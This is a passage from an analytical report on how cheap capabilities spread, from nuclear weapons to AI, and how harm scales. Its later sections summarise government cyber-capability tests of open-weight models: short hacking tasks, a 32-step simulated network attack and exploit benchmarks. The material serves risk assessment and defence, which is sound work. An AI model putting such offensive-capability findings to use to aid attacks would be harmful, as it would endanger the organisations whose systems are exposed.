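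In the spring of 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began an experiment to find out whether a country needed stolen secrets to design a bomb. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that obtains and publishes secret government records, has released redacted files from the project.

Livermore chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists who had just finished their doctorates. Robert Selden, another recent graduate, joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year for a regular job at the laboratory. They had to produce a "credible" weapon design with a "militarily significant" yield, which the rules did not define. A few such weapons were supposed to give a small country some influence in foreign affairs.

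The physicists could read anything in the open literature and use the laboratory's computers, but they had to avoid all classified information. They still needed security clearances, because American law treated any weapon design, including their own, as secret from the moment it was created. An informal committee supervised them and communicated only in writing, because the managers worried that an expert who heard an idea in conversation might reveal whether it was good with a raised eyebrow.

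The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took about three. Dobson and Selden had a rough design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, and in April 1967 they staged a "hypothetical test". They had chosen the harder of the two approaches that American designers used in 1945, partly because it was a more interesting problem, and they admitted that the other would have been much quicker. Two Livermore reviewers, F. S. Eby and Lawrence Germain, said this was a logical choice for a scientist but that a real government might care more about quick results.

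Nobody built the weapon, so whether it would have worked is a matter of expert judgment. Dobson and Selden spent months giving secret briefings to the Central Intelligence Agency, the State Department and others before they learned the answer. After the last briefing, at Livermore, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who had compiled the project's report, told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

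Some experts have doubts about the result. The Nuclear Museum notes that Eby and Germain wrote a critique of the design, but censors blacked out so much of it that outsiders cannot tell how serious their objections were. Frank did not think that just any three physicists would have succeeded, since these were in the top quarter of American physics doctorates. He also thought that even stolen blueprints would convey only some basic facts, because the understanding behind them is much harder to transfer. But the three knew that a bomb was possible, which the scientists of the 1940s were not sure of, and they had two decades of published work on explosives and nuclear physics.

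These doubts matter for a terrorist group, which may not have anyone that capable, but much less for a state, since most countries with a few good universities could find three such people. A small team using a library had matched the knowledge of 1945 within 22 years, so keeping designs secret was not going to hold down the number of nuclear powers for long.

### The scarce ingredient

The experiment left out the hardest part, producing the plutonium. Dobson and Selden assumed that their imaginary country already had plutonium, one of the two materials that can sustain the explosive chain reaction in a bomb (highly enriched uranium is the other). An appendix to their report estimated that a typical plutonium plant would cost $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, or roughly ten times as much in today's money, and would have several hundred employees. Three people could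 design the bomb part-time, but making the material required an industry, which the report called the major expense of the whole weapon.

Fissile material is therefore a limiting input, meaning a scarce resource that an attacker needs in addition to technical ability. Nearly sixty years after the experiment ended, the National Security Archive still calls access to it the most significant barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. Neither more published physics nor a faster computer removes that barrier, because the material must come from a plant that takes years to build and that other governments may notice.

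Nine states have nuclear weapons today, with an estimated 12,187 warheads between them in January 2026 (Kristensen and Korda, 2026, *World nuclear forces*). Kennedy's figure was far off, though he gave it as a warning while pressing for a ban on nuclear tests, so it would be unfair to judge it as a careful forecast. Four countries had tested a bomb when he spoke. China, Israel and India had joined them by the end of the 1970s, though Israel has never admitted it, and Pakistan and North Korea came later. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

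Scarce material is only part of the explanation, because rich allies of a nuclear power lack the bomb mainly by choice. Japan owns more than 40 tonnes of separated plutonium from its civilian power programme but has no bomb, largely because the United States has promised to defend it. South Korea has the same protection, and its defence minister repeated in August 2026 that it had no plan to build its own weapons.

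The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty makes that decision easier, because it gives each country some assurance that its neighbours have decided the same. It recognises five nuclear powers, which promise to work towards disarmament, while all other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. The members without weapons also accept safeguards, under which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors measure and count their nuclear material to check that none has been diverted to weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

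North Korea did join the treaty, in 1985. Inspectors finally got in seven years later, in 1992, and found evidence that the country had been separating plutonium without declaring it. They asked to see suspicious sites, but North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The inspectors could detect the cheating but had no power to stop it. Park and Kidron argue that North Korea differs from Iraq, Syria and Iran because Israel was willing to use force against those three and accept the consequences, while South Korea was not willing to do so against the North.

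The treaty has also been weakening. In May 2026 a third review conference in a row ended without an agreed final document, and SIPRI expects the nuclear powers' growing arsenals to undermine the treaty's legitimacy further. Physical scarcity, unlike the treaty, does not depend on anyone's good faith. This matters most for terrorists, who sign no treaties and may not fear retaliation. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and Al-Qaeda both tried to get nuclear weapons, but no such group is known to have ever had one.

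### Bostrom's easy nukes

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the material for a nuclear bomb had been easy to get. In his scenario, Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers that anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass, which is impossible in reality. Szilard wants to keep the discovery quiet, but he can persuade other physicists to stop publishing only by telling them why, which spreads the secret. Governments could close physics departments, but the researchers sent home would wonder why, and some would work it out. Governments could also ban glass or batteries and search people's homes for them. Bostrom calls this the optimistic version, and he still expects that many cities would be destroyed.

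The argument depends more on how many people could build a bomb than on how malicious they are. If *N* people are able to destroy a city and each has a probability *q* of doing so in a given year, we should expect *Nq* destroyed cities a year. As an invented example, if 100 million people could make such a bomb and one in a million of them would use it in any year, we should expect 100 destroyed cities a year. With only 100 capable groups and the same *q*, we should expect one attack in 10,000 years. This understates the risk, because a group that goes to great trouble to get a bomb is much more likely than an average person to use it. But *q* would have to be a million times higher to make up for the fall in *N*, which would mean that each of the 100 groups destroyed a city every year.

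Bostrom allows that difficulty and destructiveness trade off against each other. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one bulky bomb of a few kilotons, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could spend that year making a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years, because one success would be enough.

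There is some evidence for one step in the story, the failure of secrecy. The Livermore physicists repeated the work of the 1940s without leaked information. If a bomb had required only their design and some glass, the danger would have spread widely by the late 1960s at the latest.

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the conclusions people draw from the story. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he grants that Bostrom does not say we live in such a world, but complains that many people in technology think we are moving towards one, with guns, bombs, germs and hacking all putting more destruction within reach of small groups. Hanson has not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of these. He also worries that rules written for extreme cases turn out badly. The record on nuclear weapons supports him, because small groups seem little closer to having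 one than they were in 1945. But a missing trend is weak evidence about a new technology, which may have no history to plot. Hanson's objection also does not refute Bostrom's conditional claim that we would be in serious trouble if something that destructive became that easy.

### Toner's shrinking uranium

Bostrom imagines that bombs suddenly become easy to make. Toner instead imagines that a bomb needs a little less uranium every year and the rules against proliferation fail gradually. The yearly decline is closer to how AI gets cheaper.

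Livermore put the cost of a plutonium plant in 1967 at $60 million. If that cost had fallen about fourfold a year, as the cost of getting a fixed result from a language model does, the plant would have cost about $60,000 in 1972 and about $60 in 1977. Inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, would have been useful for perhaps two or three years, and Kennedy's guess of 15 or 20 nuclear powers would have been far too low.

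The real price could not have fallen like that, because physics sets a minimum on the material that a bomb needs. AI may also need some minimum amount of computing for a given ability, but nobody knows what it is, and developers have kept finding ways to do more with less. Toner observes that something that required a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

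### Whether chips can play the part of uranium

In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan contrast AI with nuclear weapons. They write that the effort to limit the spread of nuclear weapons included an international agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. This enormous effort was at least partly enforceable, because a bomb depends on material that is "genuinely hard to get around". They see no such physical bottleneck in AI. Developers everywhere know the core techniques, and capable rivals can match the best models within months.

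One reply is that AI also has a physical bottleneck in advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of them, using printing machines that only the Dutch firm ASML can build. That supply is at least as narrow as the supply of enriched uranium. Training a frontier model takes a huge cluster of these chips, so Kapoor and Narayanan overstate the contrast for such models. They themselves treat export controls on chips as a modest and reasonable measure.

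The reply works much less well for an open-weight model, whose users need only enough chips to run it. For smaller models, one good computer can be enough. Chips still limit how much a user can do at once, so a criminal with one machine cannot run thousands of copies of a model, but the criminal can rent more machines or use fewer copies. Bombs are different because each one needs its own fissile material, while a trained model's weights can be copied and sent to any number of people.

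A closed model's weights are a closer match for fissile material, since they are expensive to make and a company can lock them up. That protection lasts until somebody steals the weights, publishes them or trains an equal model. Training an equal model can fall to a quarter of the price within a year, while enriching uranium does not get cheaper that quickly.

A simple fission bomb is as deadly as it was in 1945, but only nine governments have one, mainly because the material is hard to make and many of the countries that could make it have chosen not to. People who warn about cheap AI usually mention how deadly the bomb is but not how expensive it is. No equally destructive ability has yet become cheap enough that anyone could have it.

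## The features that decide whether cheap capability stays dangerous

A simple fission bomb and a dose of fentanyl are each about as deadly as when they were new, but only fentanyl has killed large numbers of people in recent years. The difference comes from how many people have each thing, how often they use it and what gets in their way. One can write the harm expected in a year as four factors multiplied together:

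*H* = *N* × *a* × *s* × *D*

*N* is the number of actors (people, groups or governments) with the capability, and *a* is the average number of harmful attempts each makes per year. *s* is the chance that an attempt succeeds against current defences, accounting for whatever else the attacker needs, and *D* is the average damage from a successful attempt.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 gangs can carry out a certain fraud. Each gang tries it 10 times a year, one attempt in 100 works, and each success costs the victims $1 million. Total harm, *H*, is then $10 million a year. If the tools become cheap enough for 1,000 gangs to do it, and the harm per gang, *a* × *s* × *D*, stays at $100,000, *H* rises to $100 million. To keep *H* at $10 million, harm per gang would have to fall to $10,000, for example through half as many attempts and a fifth of the success rate. The newcomers may lower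 the average if they are less skilled than the original 100, but they may also be more reckless, which could raise it.

The US Department of Homeland Security divides risk in much the same way, into threat (roughly *N* × *a*), vulnerability (*s*) and consequence (*D*). The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) accepted this way of breaking down risk but found that, except for natural disasters, none of the department's methods were adequate for supporting decisions, because their validity was untested. The four-factor version deserves the same caution. It is useful for asking what changed in a past case but much less useful for predicting next year's total.

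In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) uses one plausible set of inputs to calculate a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years and an expected loss of $1.17 trillion. According to *The P[b(j)] of Proliferation*, by the nuclear policy think tank BASIC, those inputs include two terrorist groups, each with a 0.3 probability of trying to acquire a weapon or its material in a given year. *N* × *a* is therefore 0.6 attempts a year. A 29% chance over ten years is about 3.4% a year, so roughly one attempt in 18 would have to end in an attack, and the damage from an attack would be around $4 trillion.

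Bunn's estimate of the risk of nuclear terrorism depends heavily on *N*, the number of groups seeking a bomb, being small. The Belfer Center's *The U.S.-Russia Joint Threat Assessment of Nuclear Terrorism* names only Al-Qaeda, groups from the North Caucasus and Aum Shinrikyo as terrorists known to have sought one. With 20 equally determined groups instead of two, Bunn's estimate of the chance of an attack within ten years would be about 97%.

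Multiplying averages can also mislead, because attackers choose their targets. For example, ten equally valuable targets might each be vulnerable to 20% of attacks. If the owners of nine improve their defences until only 1% of attacks work, the average *s* drops to 2.9%. But if attackers can tell which target is still weak, they will all go there and the harm will not fall. L. A. Cox and colleagues raised this sort of objection in 2008, according to SecurityInfoWatch. They preferred models in which the defender first predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence.

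### Which factor moved

With old supercomputers, *N* grew from a few laboratories to billions of phone owners, but *s* stayed close to zero for most military uses because phone owners still lack the factories and materials.

Cheap codebreaking machines raised both *N* and *s* for DES, and the move to AES then cut *s* to nearly zero for new messages. For old recorded messages, only *D* fell, as the secrets became outdated.

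When a drug goes generic, many more companies can make it and many more patients can take it. Harm stayed low because regulators had screened the drug while it was expensive, so *s* × *D* was small before *N* rose.

Fentanyl's *D* did not change, since a fatal dose kills one person. Deaths rose sharply after 2013 mainly because more producers and sellers (*N*) made more sales (*a*). Deaths have fallen since 2023, which may have happened partly because naloxone and weaker powder lowered *s* and partly because *a* fell.

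For fission bombs, *s* and *D* have been high since 1945, but *N* has risen only from one country to nine, and *a* has been zero for 81 years. The world's safety from these weapons therefore depends almost entirely on *N* and *a*, that is, on how many countries have them and whether those countries choose to use them.

### Fixed targets, moving targets and limiting inputs

An old weapon harms a human body or a city about as easily as ever, but an old method of breaking a cipher can become useless because the cipher's users can replace it. A target becomes harder to attack only if somebody has the means and the motive to change it. Even then, changes can introduce new weaknesses. Software changes constantly, but Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that new features, new staff and even security fixes can create vulnerabilities.

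Limiting inputs keep harm low by reducing *N* or *s*. Fissile material is the clearest example. Murphy and Stone contrast biological and radiological weapons, which need a laboratory or radioactive material, with hacking, which needs only a laptop. Until recently, though, hacking was limited by the supply of skilled people. There were far more badly defended companies than trained attackers, partly because people with those skills could earn good money in legal software jobs.

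The scarcity of an input stops protecting people if the capability can replace that input. AI can supply some of the skill that hackers lacked, but not the plutonium needed for a bomb. The danger of a spreading capability therefore depends partly on which of an attacker's remaining needs it can meet.

### The cost of defence and the cost of attack

Cheaper attacks can raise *a* even when *s* and *D* stay the same. Murphy and Stone start from the rule that a criminal will not launch an attack that costs more than it returns on average. In another invented case, breaking into a small firm costs $5,000 of a skilled person's time, works one time in 50 and yields $100,000 when it works. The average return is $2,000, so no sensible criminal tries, and the firm can reasonably spend little on security. If the cost falls to $500, the same attack makes an average profit of $1,500. Every firm like this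 one becomes worth attacking, and its small security budget is no longer reasonable.

Defence gets cheaper too, so the harder question is what happens when both sides can do more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) address this in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* The offense-defense balance is the relative ease of attacking and defending. Earlier writers often expressed it as a fixed ratio, for instance that an attacker must spend $3 for every $1 the defender spends. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the ratio depends on how much both sides spend. For example, a wall along half a border is much less than half as useful as a complete one, because the enemy can walk around it.

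Their model of software attacks works as follows. A program contains *V* flaws. The attacker finds *x* of them and the defender finds *y*, both at random, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only what the defender missed, so the expected number of usable flaws is

*x* × (1 − *y*/*V*).

With 10 flaws and equal effort on both sides, this gives:

| Flaws each side finds | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 10 |
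|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usable flaws the attacker can expect | 0.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 0 |

When attacker and defender both put little effort into finding flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools for both leave the attacker with more flaws that the defender has missed. Once the defender has found more than half of all the flaws, further improvement leaves the attacker with fewer. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling. If the defender puts in twice the attacker's effort, the attacker has half as many of these missed flaws for any given share the defender has found, but the number still peaks when the defender has found half of all the flaws.

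The same pattern appears in their model of an invasion. Suppose a border has ten points, each with room for one unit of troops, and an attacker needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come and spreads its troops evenly, while the attacker puts whole units into a few points. With one unit on each side, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two or three on each side, 1.2 units get through, and with five, none do. Germany used such a gap in 1940 when it went around the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that, partly because of cost, stopped short of the Belgian border.

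Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together produce this pattern. A fully defended point must be safe. The defender must be able to cover every point if it spends enough. Lower spending must leave gaps that the attacker can exploit. One breakthrough must be enough to do real harm. Missile defence probably fails the second condition, since interceptors can miss and nobody can surround a ship with a solid wall of them. With one interceptor per missile and an even chance of each interception, an average of 5 out of 10 missiles get through, or 50 out of 100, so more spending on both sides makes things worse for the ship.

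### Where the model fails

Falling AI prices act like extra effort by both attackers and defenders, which is the performance effect. But the model covers one attacker at a time, so it leaves out the access effect, the increase in the number of attackers. Suppose both sides go from finding five flaws to finding eight. Each attacker then ends up with 1.6 flaws instead of 2.5, but if the number of attackers also doubles, their combined total rises by 28%.

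The model also assumes that defenders make the effort. Murphy and Stone think this is wrong for most companies, whose security they describe as lagging behind. Only 32% of British businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Better tools don't protect a firm that doesn't buy them. Even willing defenders may be slower than attackers, as Bengio and colleagues note, because there is no standard way to check the quality of AI security tools, which a power company has to care about and a criminal does not.

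Finding a flaw is also easier than fixing it. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes a contest in which an AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted across 54 million lines of code but patched only 61%. Aspen Digital's *beyond model restrictions* describes the same imbalance outside contests, where newer models find more flaws, faster, but repairs have not sped up to match. In the formula, *y* should count only what defenders have fixed and installed.

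Garfinkel and Dafoe assumed, for simplicity, that programmers add no new flaws while the search goes on. If they add flaws faster than defenders remove them, the defender never reaches the part of the curve where more searching favors defense. Another assumption favors the attacker too much, because two sides that use similar tools may find the same flaws, and a flaw that both know about soon stops being usable. Attackers also usually need several steps after the first break-in, and the defender may catch them at any of these.

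It is relatively easy to predict that an existing kind of attack will scale up. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance*, recall that most analysts before the First World War missed how far machine guns and barbed wire had already shifted the advantage towards defence. They accept that AI's biggest effect might be equally unforeseen.

### The adaptation buffer

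Even a cheap defence has to be ready in time. Toner describes the adaptation buffer as a window in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do, but most of them cannot do it yet. Developers can lengthen the window by holding back a capability, and better forecasting lengthens it by letting defenders start before the capability exists. The window can close early if, for instance, somebody finds a technique that suddenly makes models already on people's computers much better at hacking.

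How long defenders need depends on how quickly people replace the vulnerable things. If half of those remaining are replaced in each period *h* (the half-life), the share still exposed after a buffer of length *T* is 2^(−*T*/*h*). Six months is a reasonable length to try, since Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models lag the frontier by about four months, and *Beyond Glasswing* (Ee and Kraprayoon, 2026) estimates about eight. The middle row below uses the 159-day half-life from Empirical Security's *Remediation Half‑Life*, which is based on records of software flaws at more than 500 firms.

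| Half-life | Exposed after 6 months | Exposed after 12 months | Time until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.6% | 0.02% | 6.6 months |
| 159 days | 45% | 20% | 2.9 years |
| 5 years | 93% | 87% | 33 years |

Doubling the buffer leaves almost no systems exposed if people replace them quickly, but makes little difference if they replace them slowly. Defenders also lose buffer time by starting late. If they halve the number of exposed systems every month but start two months late, 6.3% are still exposed at six months, four times as many as if they had started at once.

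In practice, many flaws stay open longer than the smooth curve predicts. In Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, companies closed half of their flaws within a month, which matches the top row, but 16% stayed open for more than a year. The exposed share at six months must therefore have been at least 16%, ten times the 1.6% in the table. Some machines go unpatched because nobody is responsible for them, or because they run something the owner is afraid to interrupt. Equifax, an American credit bureau, learned of a serious flaw in March 2017 and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it two months later and took records on about 148 million people. An audit years earlier had recommended that the company keep an accurate list of its equipment.

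The half-life can also get longer as attackers get busier. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) uses over a billion records of flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting. In 2025, 35% of them were still open after 28 days, up from 27% the year before. The median time from detection to repair held steady at nine days, but defenders had far more to fix. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells software for this work and so has an interest in alarming findings. Still, the figures suggest that defenders may not keep up today's speed once cheap AI finds more flaws.

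Defenders have no time to patch some flaws before attackers exploit them. Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* puts the average time to exploit at minus seven days, because attackers often use a flaw before any patch for it exists. A buffer before a capability spreads can still help if defenders use it to find flaws before attackers can look for them.

Biological defences are slower to put in place than software defences. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) suggests that a few weeks' head start may have been enough for the companies that control important software, whereas vaccines, stockpiles and better buildings have long lead times. Ee and Kraprayoon make a similar point about hardware, which can stay in service for decades after somebody finds a flaw in it.

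China largely wasted a long buffer against Covid-19. It kept the virus out for about two years, but its vaccines were weaker than the Western mRNA ones and many vulnerable old people did not take them. When the government dropped its controls, a wave of deaths followed.

### Copying and recall

How fast *N* rises depends on how easily people can copy the capability. It rises slowly for bombs but can rise almost overnight for software, such as a cipher-breaking program or an AI model's weights. Each new owner of the software can run as many copies as their computers allow, which also raises *a*.

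The danger also depends on whether anyone can withdraw the capability. Regulators can pull a medicine from pharmacies, but developers cannot recall published weights, and Leicht and Phillips-Robins think the same may be true of exported chips. A mistaken release leads to a bad year if someone can recall the capability, but otherwise it stays in *N* permanently. It therefore seems reasonable to demand stronger evidence of safety before releasing a capability that nobody can withdraw.

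### Attribution and deterrence

People who expect to be caught try less often, which lowers *a*. Murphy and Stone list three things that have restrained hackers. Investigators can often identify them from reused code, working hours and other habits. Extradition treaties let prosecutors reach many of them abroad. Governments also pressure their own hackers when an attack causes trouble with other states.

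All of this depends on the attacker having something to lose and leaving traces. Murphy and Stone expect AI to weaken both restraints in hacking, since a program can write new code, work around the clock and contain no information about who is running it. They also doubt that attackers will hold back to avoid provoking a government. The group accused of the 2021 attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier, said it had not meant to cause widespread shortages. With thousands of attackers instead of dozens, one reckless attacker is enough to break any unspoken agreement to hold back.

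Deterrence works much better against nuclear states, which have a territory and a government for others to threaten, than against terrorists.

### The largest harm one actor can do

Two dangers can have the same *H* and still call for different treatment. A million frauds a year at $1,000 each cost $1 billion, the same as the average yearly cost of a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Banks can study the frauds, insure against them and get better every year, but the disaster provides no data in advance, and society may not get a second chance. In Bunn's nuclear figures, too, the expected loss comes entirely from an event that has never happened.

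*D* also determines how much exposure defenders can accept. If one success destroys a week of a company's work, leaving 16% of systems open is unpleasant but tolerable. If one success could kill millions, as with Bostrom's germ, even 1.6% might be far too much.

### Avoidance, defence and remedy

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a capability that has already spread to a given extent, rather than changing the capability or who can get it. They sort possible responses by where they interrupt the chain from someone's use of an AI system to an initial harm and then to its wider impact.

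Avoidance lowers *a* by making harmful use harder or less attractive, through criminal penalties or by keeping a resource out of reach. Defence lowers *s*, the chance that an attempt causes its initial harm. Remedy lowers *D* when an attempt succeeds. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who sends convincing fake emails to an arms manufacturer's staff to steal its designs. The company can hide staff contact details (avoidance), train people to spot such emails and let very few of them open the files (defence), and plant false documents among the real ones so that a thief learns less (remedy). For an attack on the electricity grid, remedy would include backup power for hospitals and practice at restarting the grid.

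The effects of these responses also multiply together. If each of the three cuts its own factor by 60%, harm falls to 6.4% of what it was, which more than offsets a tenfold rise in *N*. Three mediocre measures can therefore reduce harm more than one good one, provided they do not all fail for the same reason.

Whether a measure counts as a remedy or a defence depends on what one treats as the initial harm. Naloxone, for example, is a remedy if the initial harm is the overdose and a defence if it is the death.

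Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as a society's capacity to adapt. A resilient society keeps identifying threats, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they work. These steps don't happen quickly by themselves. Bernardi and colleagues note that it took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely understood. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) includes resilience in decisions about releasing models, on the grounds that the same model can be acceptable for one society but too dangerous for another, or for the same society a few years earlier.

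### Scoring the historical cases

The table rates whether each feature held harm down as the capability aged. The ratings for supercomputers cover military uses other than a first nuclear weapon, and those for DES cover the ability to break the cipher. The ratings are judgments, and counting them up would be a mistake because in a product one tiny factor can outweigh several large ones. Fission bombs do badly on most rows, but scarce material and deterrence have kept *H* at zero since 1945.

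| Did this hold harm down? | Old supercomputers | Breaking DES | Generic drugs | Illicit fentanyl | Fission bombs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A target that moves | Yes: radars and weapons changed | Yes: users could change cipher | No: the body stays the same | No: the body stays the same | No: cities cannot change much |
| Limiting inputs | Yes: materials, factories, test data | No: under $250,000 by 1998 | Partly: factories need approval | Weakly: ingredients are sometimes short | Yes: fissile material |
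| Defence cheaper than attack | Partly: newer weapons cost a lot | Yes: longer keys cost little | Yes: screening happens once | Partly: naloxone is cheap but often absent | No: shields are costly and leaky |
| Fast adaptation | Partly: military rivals kept improving | Partly: withdrawal took seven years | Yes: screening came before low prices | No: deaths rose for nine years | No: no good defence in 81 years |
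| Hard to copy, or easy to recall | At first: later there were too many to track | No: methods spread, and recorded messages stay readable | Yes: regulators can withdraw a drug | No: new producers replaced old ones | Mostly: each bomb needs its own material |
| Attribution and deterrence | Partly: licences and fines | No: a silent reader leaves no trace | Yes: makers are known and inspected | Weakly: sellers hide | Yes for states, weakly for terrorists |
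| A low ceiling on one actor's harm | Partly: it depends on what else they can build | Partly: it depends on the secrets | Mostly: a bad batch is possible | Partly: one sale kills few, but a large producer supplies many | No: one bomb can destroy a city centre |

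## How quickly AI abilities become cheap and freely available

The length of the adaptation buffer for an AI ability depends largely on how soon an open-weight model gains that ability. Several groups estimate this delay by testing an open-weight model and finding the earlier closed model it matches. If an open model from June performs like a closed model from February, the delay is four months. Most of the detailed estimates are about hacking.

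### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. It comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023.

Its first test has 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or attacking a website. Eighteen suit a technical person without security training, 25 an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience and 8 an expert with more than ten. Each model gets five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four difficulty levels as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5,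 which was five months older. When UK AISI ran similar tests from January to September 2025, open models were 6 to 10 months behind.

The second test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated attack on a company network with 32 steps across about 20 machines. UK AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier itself.

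UK AISI combines the two results into a lag of 4 to 7 months, but puts less weight on the simulated attack because it has only a few such networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for a particular step or because it loses track of a long plan. A single weakness can block every later step of the simulated attack, but it matters less in an average over 70 separate tasks. Neither test includes defenders who fight back.

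### American tests and newer models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar figure with different tests. For its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the model and ran it on its own servers. It combined the results using item response theory, a method from exam design that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each candidate together. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was close to that of Opus 4.6, a lag of four months.

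The leading models can be much better than open ones even when the lag is short. One of CAISI's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far it gets towards a working attack on each. GLM-5.2 scored 21%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months earlier and given only to selected defenders, scored 57%. Defenders can't tell from the four-month lag when an open model will match Mythos Preview, because the lag only measures how long ago a closed model had GLM-5.2's ability.

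The next leading open model was Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which came out in July. According to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), it scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of the target program, while the best closed models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In "The Last Ones" it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. It finished the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models finished six and seven times. The agencies did not convert these results into a lag in months. Moonshot later published the weights, TechInformed reports.

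Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In September, CAISI called it the most capable open-weight model at hacking, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The article, written by employees of Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, compares GLM-5.3's ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview, announced five months before the article. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, gives a longer lag of 6 to 7 months on its index of hacking ability. That would put GLM-5.3 at about the level of early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed.

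The two estimates may differ because they emphasise different skills. Z.ai reports that GLM-5.3 scored 54% on ExploitBench, close to the 57% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview, although Z.ai's scores may run a few points high (it gave GLM-5.2 24%, against CAISI's original 21%). GLM-5.3 looks weaker on long attacks. The security firm Irregular found that it completed only 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, though this was Irregular's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Open models may therefore catch up sooner on single attacks than on whole campaigns, as UK AISI's two tests also suggest.

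| Ability | Open-weight model | Lag | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking, simulated attack | GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months | UK AISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months | CAISI |
| Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
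| General ability | Best models, October 2025 estimate | 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | Best models, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General ability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months | CAISI |
| Following furniture assembly from photos | Best models, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

### Lags in general ability

The general figures from Epoch AI and CAISI differ partly because the two organizations use different tests and compare different models. Epoch AI's index combines many tests into one score, which is uncertain by several points. GLM-5.1, an open model from April 2026, scored 149.9 on this index, almost the same as the 150.0 scored by OpenAI's GPT-5, which was released eight months earlier. Yet the average lag for this period was four months. The plausible range for GLM-5.1 is about 148 to 157, so the lag in months depends a lot on how one treats near-ties.

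The choice of tests matters even more. On GPQA, a public set of graduate-level science questions, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 got 91.4%, slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 90.9%. When scores are that high, a better model can't score much higher, and developers can also tune their models to a public test. On a test that CAISI keeps private, in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 61% and Mythos Preview 80%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. Estimates of the lag that rely mainly on public tests are therefore probably too short.

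### What it costs to use an old ability

Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of reaching a given test score fell 5- to 10-fold a year up to late 2025. UK AISI offers a newer comparison for hacking, using only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

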